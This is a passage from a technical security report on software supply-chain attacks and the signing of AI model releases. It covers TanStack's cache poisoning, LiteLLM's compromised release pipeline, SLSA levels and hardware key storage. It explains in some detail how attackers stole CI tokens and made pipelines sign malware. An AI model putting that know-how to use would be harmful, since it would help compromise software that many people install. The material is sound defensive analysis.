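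Anyone with a GitHub account can copy a public repository and propose a change to the original through a pull request. GitHub can require a maintainer's approval before running tests on a newcomer's code, but one of TanStack's workflows bypassed this approval. The workflow measured how a pull request would affect the size of the packages. It used the `pull_request_target` trigger, which runs workflows automatically with the main repository's privileges. This trigger is suitable for simple jobs such as labelling pull requests, but TanStack's workflow also built the proposed code, and so ran whatever the outsider had written.

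The attackers' code altered the repository's cache, a store of downloaded packages that saves later jobs from downloading them again. The size check and the release workflow shared this cache. The attackers saved altered files under the name that the release workflow would look for, and then waited for a release. TanStack's *Postmortem* (Linsley, 2026) gives the times:

| Time on 11 May (UTC) | Event |
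|---|---|
| 10:49 | The attacker opens a pull request titled "WIP: simplify history build" |
| 11:11 | The attacker adds malicious code, and the size check runs it |
| 11:29 | The job saves the altered cache entry |
| 11:31 | The attacker removes every change from the pull request and closes it |
| 19:15 | A maintainer accepts an unrelated fix, which starts the release workflow |
| 19:20:39 | Malicious versions appear on npm |
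| 19:20:47 | The release run ends in failure |
| 19:26:14 | Malicious code in another release run publishes a further version of each package |
| 19:26:20 | That run also fails |
| About 19:50 | An outside researcher reports the attack |

The altered files remained in the cache for almost eight hours. By then the pull request contained no changes, so a maintainer who looked at it would have found nothing suspicious.

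The size check's author had seen part of the danger and had given the job that built outsiders' code read-only permissions. These limited the job's GitHub token, but the runner saves the cache with a different, internal token. The job therefore could not edit the source code but could still edit files that the release workflow would later run. A laboratory reviewing its own workflows should check what each job can save, as well as the permissions in its settings.

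The attackers needed the cache because a token from the size check would have named the wrong workflow and failed npm's identity check. Once the release workflow had loaded the cache, its build and test steps ran the altered files under the right identity. The workflow had permission to request identity tokens because it needed one to publish. The malicious code took the token from the runner's memory and used it to publish directly to npm.

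It also broke TanStack's tests, so the workflow skipped its own publishing step. Linsley writes that the publishing workflow "itself was not compromised", which is misleading because malicious code ran inside it. TanStack's security advisory, which the vulnerability database OSV reproduces as *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (2026), more accurately describes the workflow as unmodified, so reviewing the workflow file would not have exposed the attack.

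A single workflow could publish all 42 packages. Developers quoted in InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* called trusted publishing a double-edged sword because it removes long-lived passwords but lets one compromised workflow obtain credentials for every package connected to the repository.

### The spread to mistralai and guardrails-ai

The malicious packages ran a credential stealer when installed. According to OSV, it collected cloud credentials, tokens for GitHub, npm and HashiCorp Vault, and SSH private keys. It then looked up other npm packages that the victim maintained and published infected versions of them.

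By 12 May, security firms had counted at least 169 packages and 373 malicious versions on npm and PyPI, according to *Mini Shai-Hulud May 11 Wave (CVE-2026-45321)* (NewMaxx, 2026). They included `mistralai`, the library for calling Mistral's language models, on both indexes, and `guardrails-ai`, a Python library for checking the output of language models. The attack also reached two OpenAI employees' devices, which led the company to replace its certificates for the second time.

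Some of these packages may not have been infected through TanStack. The advisory describes the malware spreading through npm, which does not explain how it reached packages on PyPI. According to heise's *Supply chain attack on TanStack*, the security company Socket found the wider campaign, which its operators call "Mini Shai-Hulud", on both npm and PyPI and dates its start to 29 April.

Accounts of the campaign describe infected libraries, not altered models. But a laboratory might well install one of these libraries, say to test a model's answers before release, on a machine that also has access to its signing system. If the laboratory used Vault to issue signing certificates, an attacker who stole a Vault token could use it on another machine to request a certificate until the token expired. TanStack told everyone who had installed an affected version that day to replace all credentials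 on the machine.

Each malicious package also listed an extra dependency at an address that named TanStack's official repository and a specific commit hash. The commit existed only in the attacker's fork, but GitHub serves commits from every fork under the original repository's address, so an engineer who checked only the repository's name would have accepted the dependency. As with the Nx Console extension, the address and hash fixed which code would run but did not show that a maintainer had approved it.

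### What a token thief can do to a signed model

The same theft would work against the small laboratory if it signed with Sigstore, because malicious code in the signing job could use the job's token to sign a tampered model under the laboratory's identity. The token is safer than a raw key because the attacker has to use it before it expires, but an attacker needs little time. In the TanStack attack, the malicious packages appeared less than five minutes after the release run started.

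The attack also continued after the token expired. The altered cache entry was still there when another run started, so the malicious code got a fresh token and published again. An attacker who can get code into every release can sign something each time, even if each token lasts only minutes. TanStack ended the attack by deleting the caches of all its repositories at about 21:30.

The identity's short lifetime limits how many false signatures an attacker can make after losing access, but false signatures already in Sigstore's log still verify after their certificates expire, just as genuine ones do.

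TanStack's attackers could use the workflow's identity both to sign provenance and to publish on npm. The laboratory may be better protected, because a model hub may require a separate upload token. An attacker who signed a tampered model would then still have to steal that token or find another way to deliver the file. The laboratory loses this protection if it gives both credentials to the same job.

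TanStack also ran its tests in the workflow that had permission to request a token. If it had tested the packages in a separate job without that permission, and published from a clean job that didn't load the cache, the malicious code could not have taken a token during the tests, and the failed tests would have stopped the release. A more careful attacker might still have altered the packages without breaking the tests, and the publishing job would have signed them.

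### What SLSA Levels 2 and 3 require

SLSA stands for Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts. Its Build Track grades how well a build platform protects software and the provenance that describes it. The requirements come from SLSA's *Build*, and the last three columns show how each level would apply to attacks in this report:

| Build level | What the platform must do | Impostor package, such as `torchtriton` | Poisoned cache | Malicious dependency that the project itself installs |
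|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Produce provenance, which may be unsigned | An attacker can forge the provenance | Not prevented | Not prevented |
| 2 | Host the build, and generate and sign the provenance | Users can detect it if they check the source | Not prevented | Not prevented |
| 3 | Also isolate builds from one another and keep the provenance-signing secret away from build steps | Users can detect it if they check the source | Prevented | Not prevented |

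Level 2 provenance helps against dependency confusion. The person who uploaded the false `torchtriton` to PyPI in 2022 controlled the package name but not PyTorch's repository, so they could not have produced Level 2 provenance naming that repository as the source. An installer that required such provenance would have rejected the package despite its higher version number. As with package signatures, this works only if the installer knows which source to expect.

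Level 2 does not require the platform to isolate one build from another. SLSA describes the difference in terms of trust. At Level 2, users have to trust every developer who can influence the pipeline. At Level 3, they trust the platform, which must enforce these rules whatever the developers do:

- One build must not be able to put false entries into a cache that another build uses.
- A build must not be able to read the platform's secrets, such as the key that signs provenance.
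- A build must not be able to influence the environment of a later build.

The TanStack attack broke all of these rules. The size check altered the cache, the altered files affected the release run, and malicious code in that run obtained the identity that Sigstore used for signing.

### The dispute over Level 3

Several reports described the malicious packages as having "valid SLSA Build Level 3 attestations". An attestation is a signed statement, such as provenance. NewMaxx's headline called the malware an "SLSA-Attested npm Worm", which is accurate but does not specify the level.

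The SLSA project agreed that the attestations were cryptographically valid. They listed the correct builder, repository and workflow, because the attackers had used TanStack's own pipeline. But the project denied that the attestations met SLSA Level 3, because the platform had not isolated the builds. According to the project, npm's built-in provenance reaches Level 2.

SLSA's answer is convincing, even though it has an interest in defending its own standard, because the Level 3 rules explicitly forbid cache poisoning and access to the signing secret. The reports seem to have treated a valid signature as proof of Level 3. To know a build's level, a user has to find out how the platform separates builds and protects its signing identity.

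To reach Level 3 on GitHub, developers also have to call a shared workflow instead of writing their own, and whoever controls that workflow can compromise every build that relies on it. SLSA acknowledges that this moves the trust without removing it. A laboratory that adopts such a workflow needs to know who can change it and should pin the version it uses.

A Level 3 platform would probably have stopped this attack, but it would not have protected the laboratory from a malicious conversion library. Under SLSA, an artifact's level does not depend on the levels of its dependencies. If the laboratory's own build instructions install the library, the library can alter the weights even in a properly isolated build, and the platform will still sign an accurate record of that build.

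SLSA suggests that independent parties could build the same software on their own machines and compare the results. This would expose a poisoned cache, which the other builders would not share, but not a malicious conversion library that every builder had installed, because they would all produce the same altered model. Liu and Tsai found that many quantized models also come with too little information for anyone to repeat the conversion.

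Nine days before the attack, Adventures in Nodeland's *Why “Trusted Publishing” Can’t Save Us from Social Engineering* (2026) argued that provenance identifies the publisher but cannot show that the publisher meant to release the package. The post's example was the Axios compromise, which fits poorly because that attacker bypassed the project's usual pipeline. TanStack fits much better, since its malicious packages came from the pipeline that users were supposed to expect. But the post goes too far in calling provenance "worse than useless" once an attacker has taken over the publisher's identity, as an earlier attack on a machine-learning package shows.

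### What signing records revealed about Ultralytics

Ultralytics publishes a widely used Python package for computer vision. Between 4 and 7 December 2024, attackers released four malicious versions that mined cryptocurrency on victims' computers, according to *Ultralytics Python Package Compromise Deploys Cryptominer* (Schulz, Tracey and colleagues, 2024).

Ultralytics used trusted publishing, so PyPI had provenance for its normal releases and Sigstore's log had matching entries. PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) describes how investigators used these records to trace the attack. Versions 8.3.41 and 8.3.42 had valid provenance from the project's real workflow, so investigators concluded that the malicious code had entered through the source repository or during the build, not through an upload with a stolen password. They later found that the attacker had targeted the build cache.

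Versions 8.3.45 and 8.3.46 had no provenance and matched nothing in the source repository. The attacker had uploaded them with an old PyPI token that nobody had revoked. PyPI thinks the token may have been left over from before the project adopted trusted publishing.

| Malicious releases | How the attacker published them | Provenance | If users had required provenance from the usual workflow |
|---|---|---|---|
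| Ultralytics 8.3.41 and 8.3.42 | Through the real workflow, using a poisoned cache | Valid | Accepted |
| Ultralytics 8.3.45 and 8.3.46 | With an old upload token | None | Rejected |
| TanStack, 84 versions | With a token from the real workflow | Valid | Accepted |

A laboratory that moves from a raw signing key to Sigstore faces a risk similar to the one posed by the old token. If the old key stays in the pipeline and users still trust the matching public key, an attacker who steals the old key can sign with it and bypass Sigstore. To get the full benefit of keyless signing, the laboratory has to remove the old key and get users to stop accepting it.

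Removing a bad release also does not repair the workflow that produced it. Snyk's *Ultralytics AI Pwn Request Supply Chain Attack* (2024) reports that Ultralytics 8.3.41 was available for about 12 hours before it was removed, and that 8.3.42 came out three and a half hours later. A laboratory should clear its caches and find the cause before building a replacement model.

Seventeen months before the attack on TanStack, PyPI warned publishers in its analysis against `pull_request_target` and shared caches in release builds. Linsley admits that TanStack had never audited its use of the `pull_request_target` trigger, though developers had long known it was dangerous.

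### Reused code from tj-actions

TanStack's attackers took their method of reading the token from the March 2025 compromise of tj-actions/changed-files, a popular GitHub action that lists the files a change affects. The 2025 attackers modified the action to print secrets from the runner into the workflow's log. Anyone could read these logs in public repositories, so the attackers did not need to send the secrets elsewhere. StepSecurity, which discovered the attack, found no evidence that they had sent them anywhere, according to Security Affairs.

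CISA's *Supply Chain Compromise of Third-Party GitHub Action, CVE-2025-30066* (2025) lists access keys, GitHub and npm tokens, and private RSA keys among the secrets at risk. CISA does not say what the RSA keys were for. Software publishers often sign with such keys, but people also use them for other things, such as logging in to servers. The case still shows that private keys can end up where any action in the job can read them.

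The TanStack malware contained the same script for reading the runner's memory, with a comment crediting its source. Linsley thinks this helped researchers identify the attack quickly.

### Publications from failed runs

Both release runs that published malicious packages ended in failure. This was a clear warning, because a run that fails its tests should not publish anything. According to SLSA, ordinary provenance-checking tools do not verify whether the run succeeded, but an alert on publications from failed runs would have caught the attack within minutes.

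TanStack's timeline supports this. The first run failed eight seconds after its packages appeared on npm and almost five and a half minutes before the second batch appeared. A person could hardly have reacted in time, but an automatic system that cancelled all running releases might have prevented the second batch.

SLSA also estimates that an alert could have shortened users' exposure by hours, which seems optimistic. TanStack had no monitoring of its own, but an outside researcher reported the attack about half an hour after it began, so an alert would have saved roughly half an hour. Most of the remaining delay came after the discovery, because npm does not let publishers withdraw a package that other packages depend on, so TanStack had to ask npm's staff to remove the files.

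TanStack was lucky that the malware broke its tests. A more careful attacker could have let the run succeed, and this alert would not have gone off. A model publisher therefore still needs to compare Sigstore's log with its own list of approved releases, a check that works whether or not the run succeeds.

### Changes to GitHub and npm

GitHub has since closed the route that the attackers used. On 18 June, GitHub (2026) announced that the standard action for downloading a repository's code would refuse common ways of running an outsider's code with the project's privileges, though owners can switch this protection off. On 26 June, GitHub's *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026) announced that workflows which outsiders can trigger may read the main branch's cache but no longer write to it.

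TanStack had already replaced the `pull_request_target` trigger with `workflow_run`, according to heise's *After cyberattacks*. That alone might not have been enough, because GitHub had also been giving cache write access to `workflow_run` jobs triggered by an outsider's pull request. But TanStack turned off its caches too, so its release jobs could no longer load a poisoned one.

GitHub's rule is narrower than SLSA's. Workflows that start when a maintainer accepts a change, or on a schedule, can still write to the shared cache. If one of them installs a compromised package, the package's code may be able to alter files that the release job later restores. SLSA Level 3 would forbid this too. GitHub now has a `cache-mode` setting that limits cache access for a particular workflow or job. The laboratory could use it to protect its cache, but running the signing job without a cache would be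 simpler, although the release would be slower.

Linsley's most general criticism was that trusted publishing included no review of individual releases. Any code that ran in the workflow could obtain a token and publish. In May 2026, npm introduced an optional remedy called staged publishing. According to GitHub, a new version waits until a person approves it with two-factor authentication, so a token from the pipeline is no longer enough to publish. If TanStack had required this, the 84 versions would not have reached users unless a maintainer had approved them.

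The same safeguard would be weaker on a model hub, because an attacker could distribute the signed model through another site. The laboratory would therefore need a person to approve the exact files before the pipeline signs them, rather than at upload.

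## LiteLLM, 2026: stolen credentials make the release pipeline sign

In October 2026, an attacker used stolen GitHub tokens to make LiteLLM's release pipeline sign and publish malware. The attacker posed as the company's engineers to edit the pipeline, start a release and approve it, whereas TanStack's attackers had needed to get their own code into a release job and take its identity token. LiteLLM had rebuilt this pipeline less than seven months earlier, after losing its publishing credentials in March.

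### March: a security scanner next to the publishing token

LiteLLM's pipeline checked for known vulnerabilities with Trivy, an open-source scanner from Aqua Security. In late February, an attacker exploited an unsafe `pull_request_target` workflow, the kind that later exposed TanStack, and stole an access token for Aqua's automated GitHub account, according to Trend Micro. Aqua disclosed the theft on 1 March and began replacing its credentials, but attackers were using the account again eighteen days later. Boost Security Labs' *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* reports that a group called TeamPCP published a malicious Trivy 0.69.4 through the account and changed 75 of the 76 version tags on Trivy's GitHub action.

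In *Security Townhall Updates*, LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), give three reasons why this reached their releases. The pipeline installed Trivy without pinning its version, all its steps shared one CircleCI environment, and that environment's variables included long-lived credentials for publishing to PyPI and to container registries. Dholakia and Jaff believe the malicious scanner read these variables while it ran.

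Trend Micro considers scanners especially dangerous because they need to read so much of what they scan, including environment variables. But a scanner that looks for vulnerable packages doesn't need a publishing token. LiteLLM could have run Trivy in a separate job without that token, where the malicious version would have found much less to steal.

On 24 March at 10:39 UTC, the attackers uploaded LiteLLM 1.82.7 to PyPI, followed soon after by 1.82.8. Each contained a credential stealer. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), early evidence suggested that the attackers had uploaded them directly, without using LiteLLM's pipeline. PyPI quarantined both versions after about 40 minutes.

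A bug in the malware helped expose it. Version 1.82.8 included a file that ran whenever Python started. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* explains that this file launched another Python process, which ran the file again, and this repeated until one user's computer ran out of memory. The user traced the problem to LiteLLM and published the finding. Malware that used less memory might have gone undetected much longer.

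The attack did a lot of damage in those forty minutes. Help Net Security reports that in August the security company Hudson Rock linked a 153-gigabyte archive stolen in the attack to 2,488 corporate domains, including those of AWS, Samsung and Cisco. People who ran LiteLLM's official container image were not affected, because its build pinned its dependencies to specific versions.

The attackers could not have taken an image-signing key in March, since LiteLLM had not yet begun to sign its images.

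### The pipeline LiteLLM built afterwards

LiteLLM released version 1.83.0 from a new pipeline on 30 March. Dholakia, in *Announcing CI/CD v2 for LiteLLM*, lists the main changes:

- Security scans and unit tests run in isolated environments.
- Validation and release take place in separate repositories, so that an attacker who gets into one is further from the release credentials.
- The pipeline uses trusted publishing for PyPI and no longer stores an upload token.
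- Nobody can move a Docker release tag to a different image after publication. LiteLLM still had to arrange this for GHCR, GitHub's container registry.
- Cosign, Sigstore's tool for signing container images, signs every release image.

LiteLLM also allowed only one account, tied to a particular office laptop, to publish releases, according to the article *LiteLLM* in the German trade magazine IT-Administrator.

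Most of these changes are sensible responses to what happened in March, but the image signing is odder because the malware was in Python packages, which cosign did not cover. LiteLLM also signed every image with the same stored private key, so it removed one long-lived secret from its releases and added another. Dholakia described signed build provenance as a later step.

### From a published key to version 1.107.0

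The October attack began with a mistake on 27 May. LiteLLM was using its own Agent Platform, a tool for running AI agents that write code, and somebody committed a configuration file containing the platform's master key to a public repository. The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) quotes LiteLLM's root-cause report, which says the team quickly noticed the error, overwrote the commit and identified the exposed keys for revocation. But nobody revoked the master key, so it still worked for anyone who might already have copied it.

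The key still worked 136 days later. On 10 October the attacker used it to enter the Agent Platform and take a GitHub token, then used that token to obtain two more. The release followed on 21 October. These are the main times, in UTC, from The Hacker News:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10 October, 22:11–22:12 | The attacker runs workflows that send out the GitHub tokens of two engineers |
| 21 October, 10:08–11:08 | The attacker overrides branch protection and changes the release pipeline's source |
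| 11:39 | The pipeline publishes LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI |
| 11:46 | The pipeline publishes the container images |
| 11:53 | The attacker starts deleting the records of the release runs |
| 12:06 | Lidor Machluf, a researcher at the security company Upwind, reports the attack |
| 13:23 | PyPI quarantines the package |
| 14:20 | LiteLLM finishes removing or replacing the affected Docker Hub tags |

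The new source was `Berri-AI/litellm`, a lookalike of the real repository, `BerriAI/litellm`, which has no hyphen. The pipeline built the code in the lookalike, and the official source code for 1.107.0 on GitHub never contained the malware, according to IT-Administrator. So reviewing the official code would not have exposed the attack.

Machluf reported the package 27 minutes after publication. PyPI quarantined it 77 minutes later, so users could install it for 104 minutes. The malicious container images were available for 154 minutes, including 134 after the report. Wiz puts the PyPI quarantine three minutes earlier, at 13:20, and counted about 49,000 downloads, according to The Vanguard USA.

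LiteLLM normally has about 23 million downloads a week, or some 237,000 in 104 minutes, so the malicious version had roughly a fifth of the usual downloads, perhaps because many users pin the version they install. A minimum release age of one day would have blocked it, as it would have blocked both March versions.

LiteLLM first suspected that the attacker had taken the GitHub tokens from the logs of an internal LiteLLM installation, where it had found an unexpected account. Help Net Security and IT-Administrator both reported this theory, which LiteLLM replaced with the root-cause report two days after the attack. Such logs are still a risk, because LiteLLM had observed that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, sometimes includes a user's GitHub token in a response, and a gateway that records responses then stores the token too. A laboratory whose engineers use coding agents through such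 a gateway should assume that the gateway's logs may contain credentials.

### A token with far too much power

The Agent Platform's agents needed a GitHub token to file pull requests. LiteLLM gave the platform an unrestricted token belonging to an owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation. Anyone who stole the token had an owner's access to every repository.

Because of this, a leak from an experimental tool let the attacker take over the release process. LiteLLM could instead have created a separate account for the platform that could propose changes to a few repositories but not edit workflows or settings. With that account, the attacker could still have read some code and submitted pull requests, but to change the release pipeline they would have needed an engineer to accept a malicious change, or a second weakness elsewhere.

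With the owner's token, the attacker pushed commits to temporary branches in two internal repositories. The commits triggered workflows that sent the tokens of two engineers with maintainer rights to an outside address. The attacker deleted the two workflow runs minutes later.

Those workflows must have had access to the engineers' tokens. That was a second mistake, because each job already has its own temporary token. All the stolen tokens came from GitHub's command-line program, as did the one that attackers stole from an Nx contributor in May. Anyone who holds such a token can act as the user, and LiteLLM's tokens still worked 11 days after the theft.

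A missing run record can itself be a sign of intrusion. LiteLLM could have discovered the intrusion on 10 October if it had copied its workflow records to a system that GitHub accounts could not edit and set an alert for deletions.

### Two approvals by one attacker

LiteLLM normally required an authorised engineer to start a release and the special account on the office device to approve it. Earlier in the week of the attack, LiteLLM relaxed this rule so that any engineer could start a release and any other could approve it, because it wanted to publish bug fixes more often, including fixes for older versions.

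The attacker already had two engineers' tokens, so they used one to start the release and the other to approve it.

Separation of duties means that no single person should be able to complete a sensitive action alone. LiteLLM's relaxed rule only appeared to enforce this. GitHub could check that the two accounts were different, but it could not detect that one person was using both. A token is also a poor form of approval because software can present it even when the engineer is not at a computer. By contrast, npm's staged publishing prompts for two-factor authentication at the moment of approval.

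LiteLLM (2026) wrote on the day of the attack that the attacker had to defeat "multiple independent security controls". LiteLLM has since marked that post as partly inaccurate, and it is hard to call the controls independent when one credential led to the failure of all of them. With the owner's token, the attacker could override branch protection and steal the engineers' tokens, which satisfied the approval rule.

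The original rule would certainly have made the attack harder, because none of the three tokens belonged to the account on the office device. But it might not have stopped the attack, since the person with the owner's token had already overridden branch protection and might have been able to change the approval rule too. A device requirement is a strong control only if neither the people who release software nor anyone who steals their tokens can switch it off.

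The timing may have been luck. The attacker had held the tokens for more than a week when LiteLLM changed the rule, and attacked within about two days after the change. Someone with access to every repository could have been watching for such a change, but there is no evidence of this.

### What LiteLLM signed, and with which key

LiteLLM says that its "own release pipeline built, signed and published" the malicious version. This is a clear case of signing misuse. The signatures LiteLLM documents are on its container images and on its Helm chart, a package of settings for running LiteLLM on a cluster. LiteLLM's *Docker Image Security Guide* makes it possible to work out which method applied when:

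| Artifact | Signing method |
|---|---|
| Images before 1.83.0 | None |
| GHCR images from 1.83.0 until the attack | Cosign with the first stored key |
| Malicious 1.107.0 image on GHCR | Almost certainly the first stored key |
| GHCR images from 24 October to 15 November | Cosign with a second stored key |
| GHCR images and the Helm chart from 15 November | Keyless, through Sigstore |

The entry for 1.107.0 is a safe inference. LiteLLM says it has signed every GHCR image since 1.83.0, and it tells users to trust the first key only on images published before 1.107.0.

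The meaning of "signed" is less clear for the Python package. Trusted publishing can produce signed provenance, as it did for Ultralytics, but neither the guide nor Dholakia's March announcement says that LiteLLM's Python packages had it. A user who installed 1.107.0 with pip may have had no LiteLLM signature to check.

LiteLLM replaced the first key on 23 October. The guide does not say whether the attacker had copied it. The attacker didn't need to, because they were already using the pipeline to sign. But someone who can rewrite a pipeline that uses a stored key may also be able to make it send that key elsewhere, and this attacker had already used workflows to steal tokens. LiteLLM was therefore right to assume the key had been stolen.

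If the attacker has a copy of the first signing key, that key's signature on a new image doesn't show that the image came from LiteLLM. A check against the old public key will still succeed, so users have to apply LiteLLM's cut-off date themselves.

Since 15 November, LiteLLM has had no long-lived image-signing key that could be stolen. It tells users to require a certificate for one workflow file on the main branch of its release repository, and to avoid looser patterns that other workflows might match. This is an improvement, but it would not have prevented the October attack. An attacker who edited that file on that branch would receive a certificate with the identity that users expect.

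### Which of the March controls held

| Control added after March | What happened in October |
|---|---|
| No stored PyPI token | Held, but the attacker published through the pipeline instead |
| Separate release repository | Bypassed with the owner's token, which covered every repository |
| Isolated scans and tests | Irrelevant, since the attacker did not come through a scan or test |
| Unchangeable release tags | Apparently held for earlier versions, but tags such as `latest` pointed to the malicious image |
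| Signed images | Bypassed, because the pipeline signed the malware |
| Approval from the office device | Already relaxed by LiteLLM |

Branch protection, which stops people from changing important code without review, also failed. Enterprise customers who used LiteLLM's private registry were unaffected.

LiteLLM had designed its new pipeline mainly to keep a malicious tool such as Trivy away from the publishing credentials, and there is no sign that one reached them. But in October the attacker had the powers of the people who ran the pipeline and could change which code it treated as trusted, so keeping secrets away from untrusted code was little use.

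As in the Ultralytics case, users who required provenance from the usual pipeline could have rejected the direct uploads in March but not the October version. Rejecting the March uploads this way would have required LiteLLM to produce provenance for its normal releases.

According to Help Net Security, the security company Socket found that the malicious image's build records named the wrong source repository, `Berri-AI/litellm`. An automated check against the correct name would have rejected the image, although a person might well have overlooked the extra hyphen.

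### The same attack on a model release

In the small laboratory's pipeline, the equivalent of the lookalike repository would be a cloud storage folder containing tampered weights. An attacker with an owner's token would only have to change the address the release job fetches the model from. The OpenSSF tool would then sign the tampered weights, even if the key were in a hardware security module, and every user's check would succeed.

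The laboratory could add provenance that names the source of the weights, and users could check both the provenance and the signer. They would then detect an attacker who used a different folder, as the LiteLLM attacker used a different repository, but not one who replaced the weights in the correct folder. Changing source code in the real repository leaves a commit that someone may notice, but a human reviewer would see little difference between the old weights and the new ones.

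A stronger check is to record the hashes of the weights when the engineers finish testing them, and to have the signing system refuse to sign files with any other hash. Format conversion changes the hashes, so the engineers need to test the converted files and record their hashes. The list of approved hashes must also be stored where a repository owner cannot edit it. Otherwise an attacker with the same level of access as the LiteLLM attacker would change the list as well as the address.

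The laboratory should also set alerts for changes to the release rules. LiteLLM's attacker began changing them at 10:08, 91 minutes before the package appeared, and finished by 11:08, 31 minutes before it appeared. That is enough time for an engineer to stop a release if the alert goes to someone outside the affected accounts.

LiteLLM relaxed its approval rule because relying on one device in one office was inconvenient for a team that wanted to release every day. A laboratory that signs models will probably face the same pressure when it has an urgent fix to publish. Registering a second approval device in advance would be safer than accepting an ordinary GitHub token in place of the device.

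## Hardware-backed key storage: what it stops and what it does not

Hardware-backed storage makes a signing key much harder to extract, but an attacker may still be able to sign files with it. If HashiCorp had kept its signing key in a hardware security module (HSM) in 2021, Codecov's altered script could not have copied the key from the pipeline's variables. An HSM would not have helped LiteLLM in October 2026, because the attacker made the pipeline do the signing. In 2012, attackers obtained valid Adobe signatures on three malicious files with a key that, according to Adobe, never left its HSM.

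### How a device signs

A publisher can keep a key in several kinds of hardware. An HSM is a dedicated machine or circuit board, usually in a data centre. A hardware token is a USB device or smartcard that one engineer can carry. A cloud key service lets customers use keys inside HSMs that the cloud provider runs. They all sign in much the same way:

1. The caller authenticates with a PIN, a password or a cloud credential.
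2. The caller names a key and sends the digest of whatever it wants signed.
3. The device checks that this caller may use the key, computes the signature internally and returns it.

Malicious code on the caller's machine can see the digest and the signature, but it cannot work out the private key from them.

If an engineer generates a key in an ordinary file and then imports it into an HSM, copies may survive in a backup or a repository, and a thief can use those copies without the HSM. Generating a new key inside the HSM is safer. The engineer should also mark the key as non-exportable when creating it, because some devices otherwise let an authorised caller export a copy.

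Key attestation lets a device prove that it generated a key itself. The manufacturer installs a separate key and certificate in each device at the factory, and the device uses them to sign a statement that it made the new key and will not export it. Anyone with the manufacturer's certificate can check the statement, but it does not show who possesses the device or what they will sign with it. A model signature looks the same whether the key was in an HSM or a text file, so users who want to know how the key was stored have to ask the publisher.

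### Backups

A publisher that keeps its signing key in only one device loses the key if the device fails. Many HSMs therefore allow wrapped backups, in which the device encrypts the private key with another key, the wrapping key, before exporting it. Another device with the same wrapping key can restore the private key. But anyone who can order a wrapped export and knows the wrapping key can recover the private key on an ordinary computer, so the pipeline's account should have permission only to sign.

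eMudhra, an Indian certification authority, showed in 2026 how badly a transfer between devices can go. In April 2025 it had generated 16 key pairs on HSMs from one manufacturer, Utimaco, and wanted to move them to HSMs from another, Crypto4A. According to iTnews' *eMudhra fiasco widens*, its engineers wrote their own script for the move and switched off the source module's "FIPS-approved mode", in which the module follows the rules of its US security certification. One line of the script kept only the first byte of eight of the private keys.

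An intact key of this type is a number of about 116 digits. *eMudhra security incident* (Mahadik, 2026) reports that the truncated keys were numbers from 4 to 237, so anyone could have found them by trying every number up to 255. Two of the eight affected certificates were for code signing. The certificates were public for about 18 months and passed two rounds of audits before an outside researcher noticed the problem.

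The other eight keys were not truncated, and eMudhra at first said they were safe. It later found that their secret parts had been in the ordinary memory of the computer that ran the script, and revoked these keys too.

A model publisher can guard against truncation by recording the public key when the device generates the pair. After restoring a backup, an engineer signs a test message and verifies the signature with the recorded public key. eMudhra admitted that nothing in its procedure compared the certified keys with the originals. Exposure in memory is harder to detect afterwards, so a publisher should use the manufacturer's backup method rather than write its own. The publisher could also avoid moving keys by generating a different key in a second device and giving users both public keys in advance, much as HashiCorp did with its subkeys.

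### Signing a manifest through PKCS #11

The OpenSSF tool can use any of these devices if the manufacturer or cloud provider supplies a PKCS #11 library for it. Sigstore gives the command:

```
model_signing sign pkcs11-key --signature model.sig \
  --pkcs11_uri "pkcs11:..." /path/to/your/model
```

The dots stand for the address of the key. For the small laboratory, it might be:

```
pkcs11:token=release;object=model-key?module-path=/usr/lib/hsm.so&pin-source=/run/secrets/pin
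```

Here `token` identifies the device and `object` identifies the key. The tool loads the manufacturer's library from `module-path` and reads the PIN from the file named in `pin-source`. Keeping the PIN in a file is safer than writing it into the address, because commands often end up in logs.

After the tool builds the manifest, it logs in to the device and requests a signature on the manifest's digest. With a P-256 key, one of the three types the tool accepts, the digest is normally 32 bytes and the signature 64. The device never receives the model, so it cannot check the model for tampering.

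Before the first release, the publisher copies the public key from the device into a file. Users verify the model with that file, just as they would for a raw key.

The runner no longer holds the signing key, but it still holds something that lets it sign:

| Where the key is | What the runner or computer holds | Who could misuse it |
|---|---|---|
| Token in an engineer's computer | A PIN | Malware on that computer while the token is plugged in |
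| HSM on the publisher's network | A PIN and a network connection to the HSM | Anyone with the PIN on a machine from which the HSM accepts logins |
| Cloud key service, stored credential | A long-lived credential | Anyone with a copy, usually from anywhere, until somebody cancels it |
| Cloud key service, identity token | A temporary cloud role | Malicious code in the job, or anyone who copies the role's credentials before they expire |

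Malicious code inside the signing tool may not need the PIN, because the tool has already opened an authenticated session with the device. The `module-path` setting also needs protection. An attacker who can change it can make the tool load a fake library and pass it the PIN.

Some tokens produce a signature only when somebody touches them, which stops malware from signing when nobody is present. But the token usually has no screen to show what it is signing, so malware can wait until the engineer expects to touch it and then substitute a different digest. A runner in a cloud data centre also has nobody to touch the token, so this method suits a laboratory that signs releases by hand.

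### Microsoft's keys after Storm-0558

In 2023, a Chinese hacking group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 used a stolen Microsoft signing key, which protected logins rather than software, to forge login tokens and read email at more than 20 organisations, including US government departments. Microsoft at first thought the key had leaked in a crash dump, a copy of a program's memory saved after a failure. It later said it had found no dump containing the key. The US Cyber Safety Review Board concluded in 2024 that Microsoft did not know how or when the group had obtained the key.

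In September 2024, Microsoft announced that it was generating, storing and rotating its token-signing keys in its cloud HSM service, for both personal accounts and its business login system, Entra ID. This addresses the suspected but unconfirmed route, theft through a crash dump, because the dump cannot contain a key that was never in the program's memory.

An intruder who controlled the program that requests signatures could still make the HSM sign false tokens. Microsoft seems to have recognised this, since it reported in April 2025 that it was also moving the signing programs into confidential virtual machines, which are designed to protect running software from the computer that hosts it.

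### Adobe, 2012: three valid signatures from a protected key

In September 2012, Adobe announced that it had received two malicious programs with valid Adobe signatures. Adobe's *Security Advisory* (2012) lists three signed files:

| File | Purpose | Time of signature (US Pacific time) |
|---|---|---|
| `myGeeksmail.dll` | Apparently a malicious add-on for a web server | 25 July, 20:48:59 |
| `libeay32.dll` | A library from OpenSSL that the password tool uses | 26 July, 20:44:13 |
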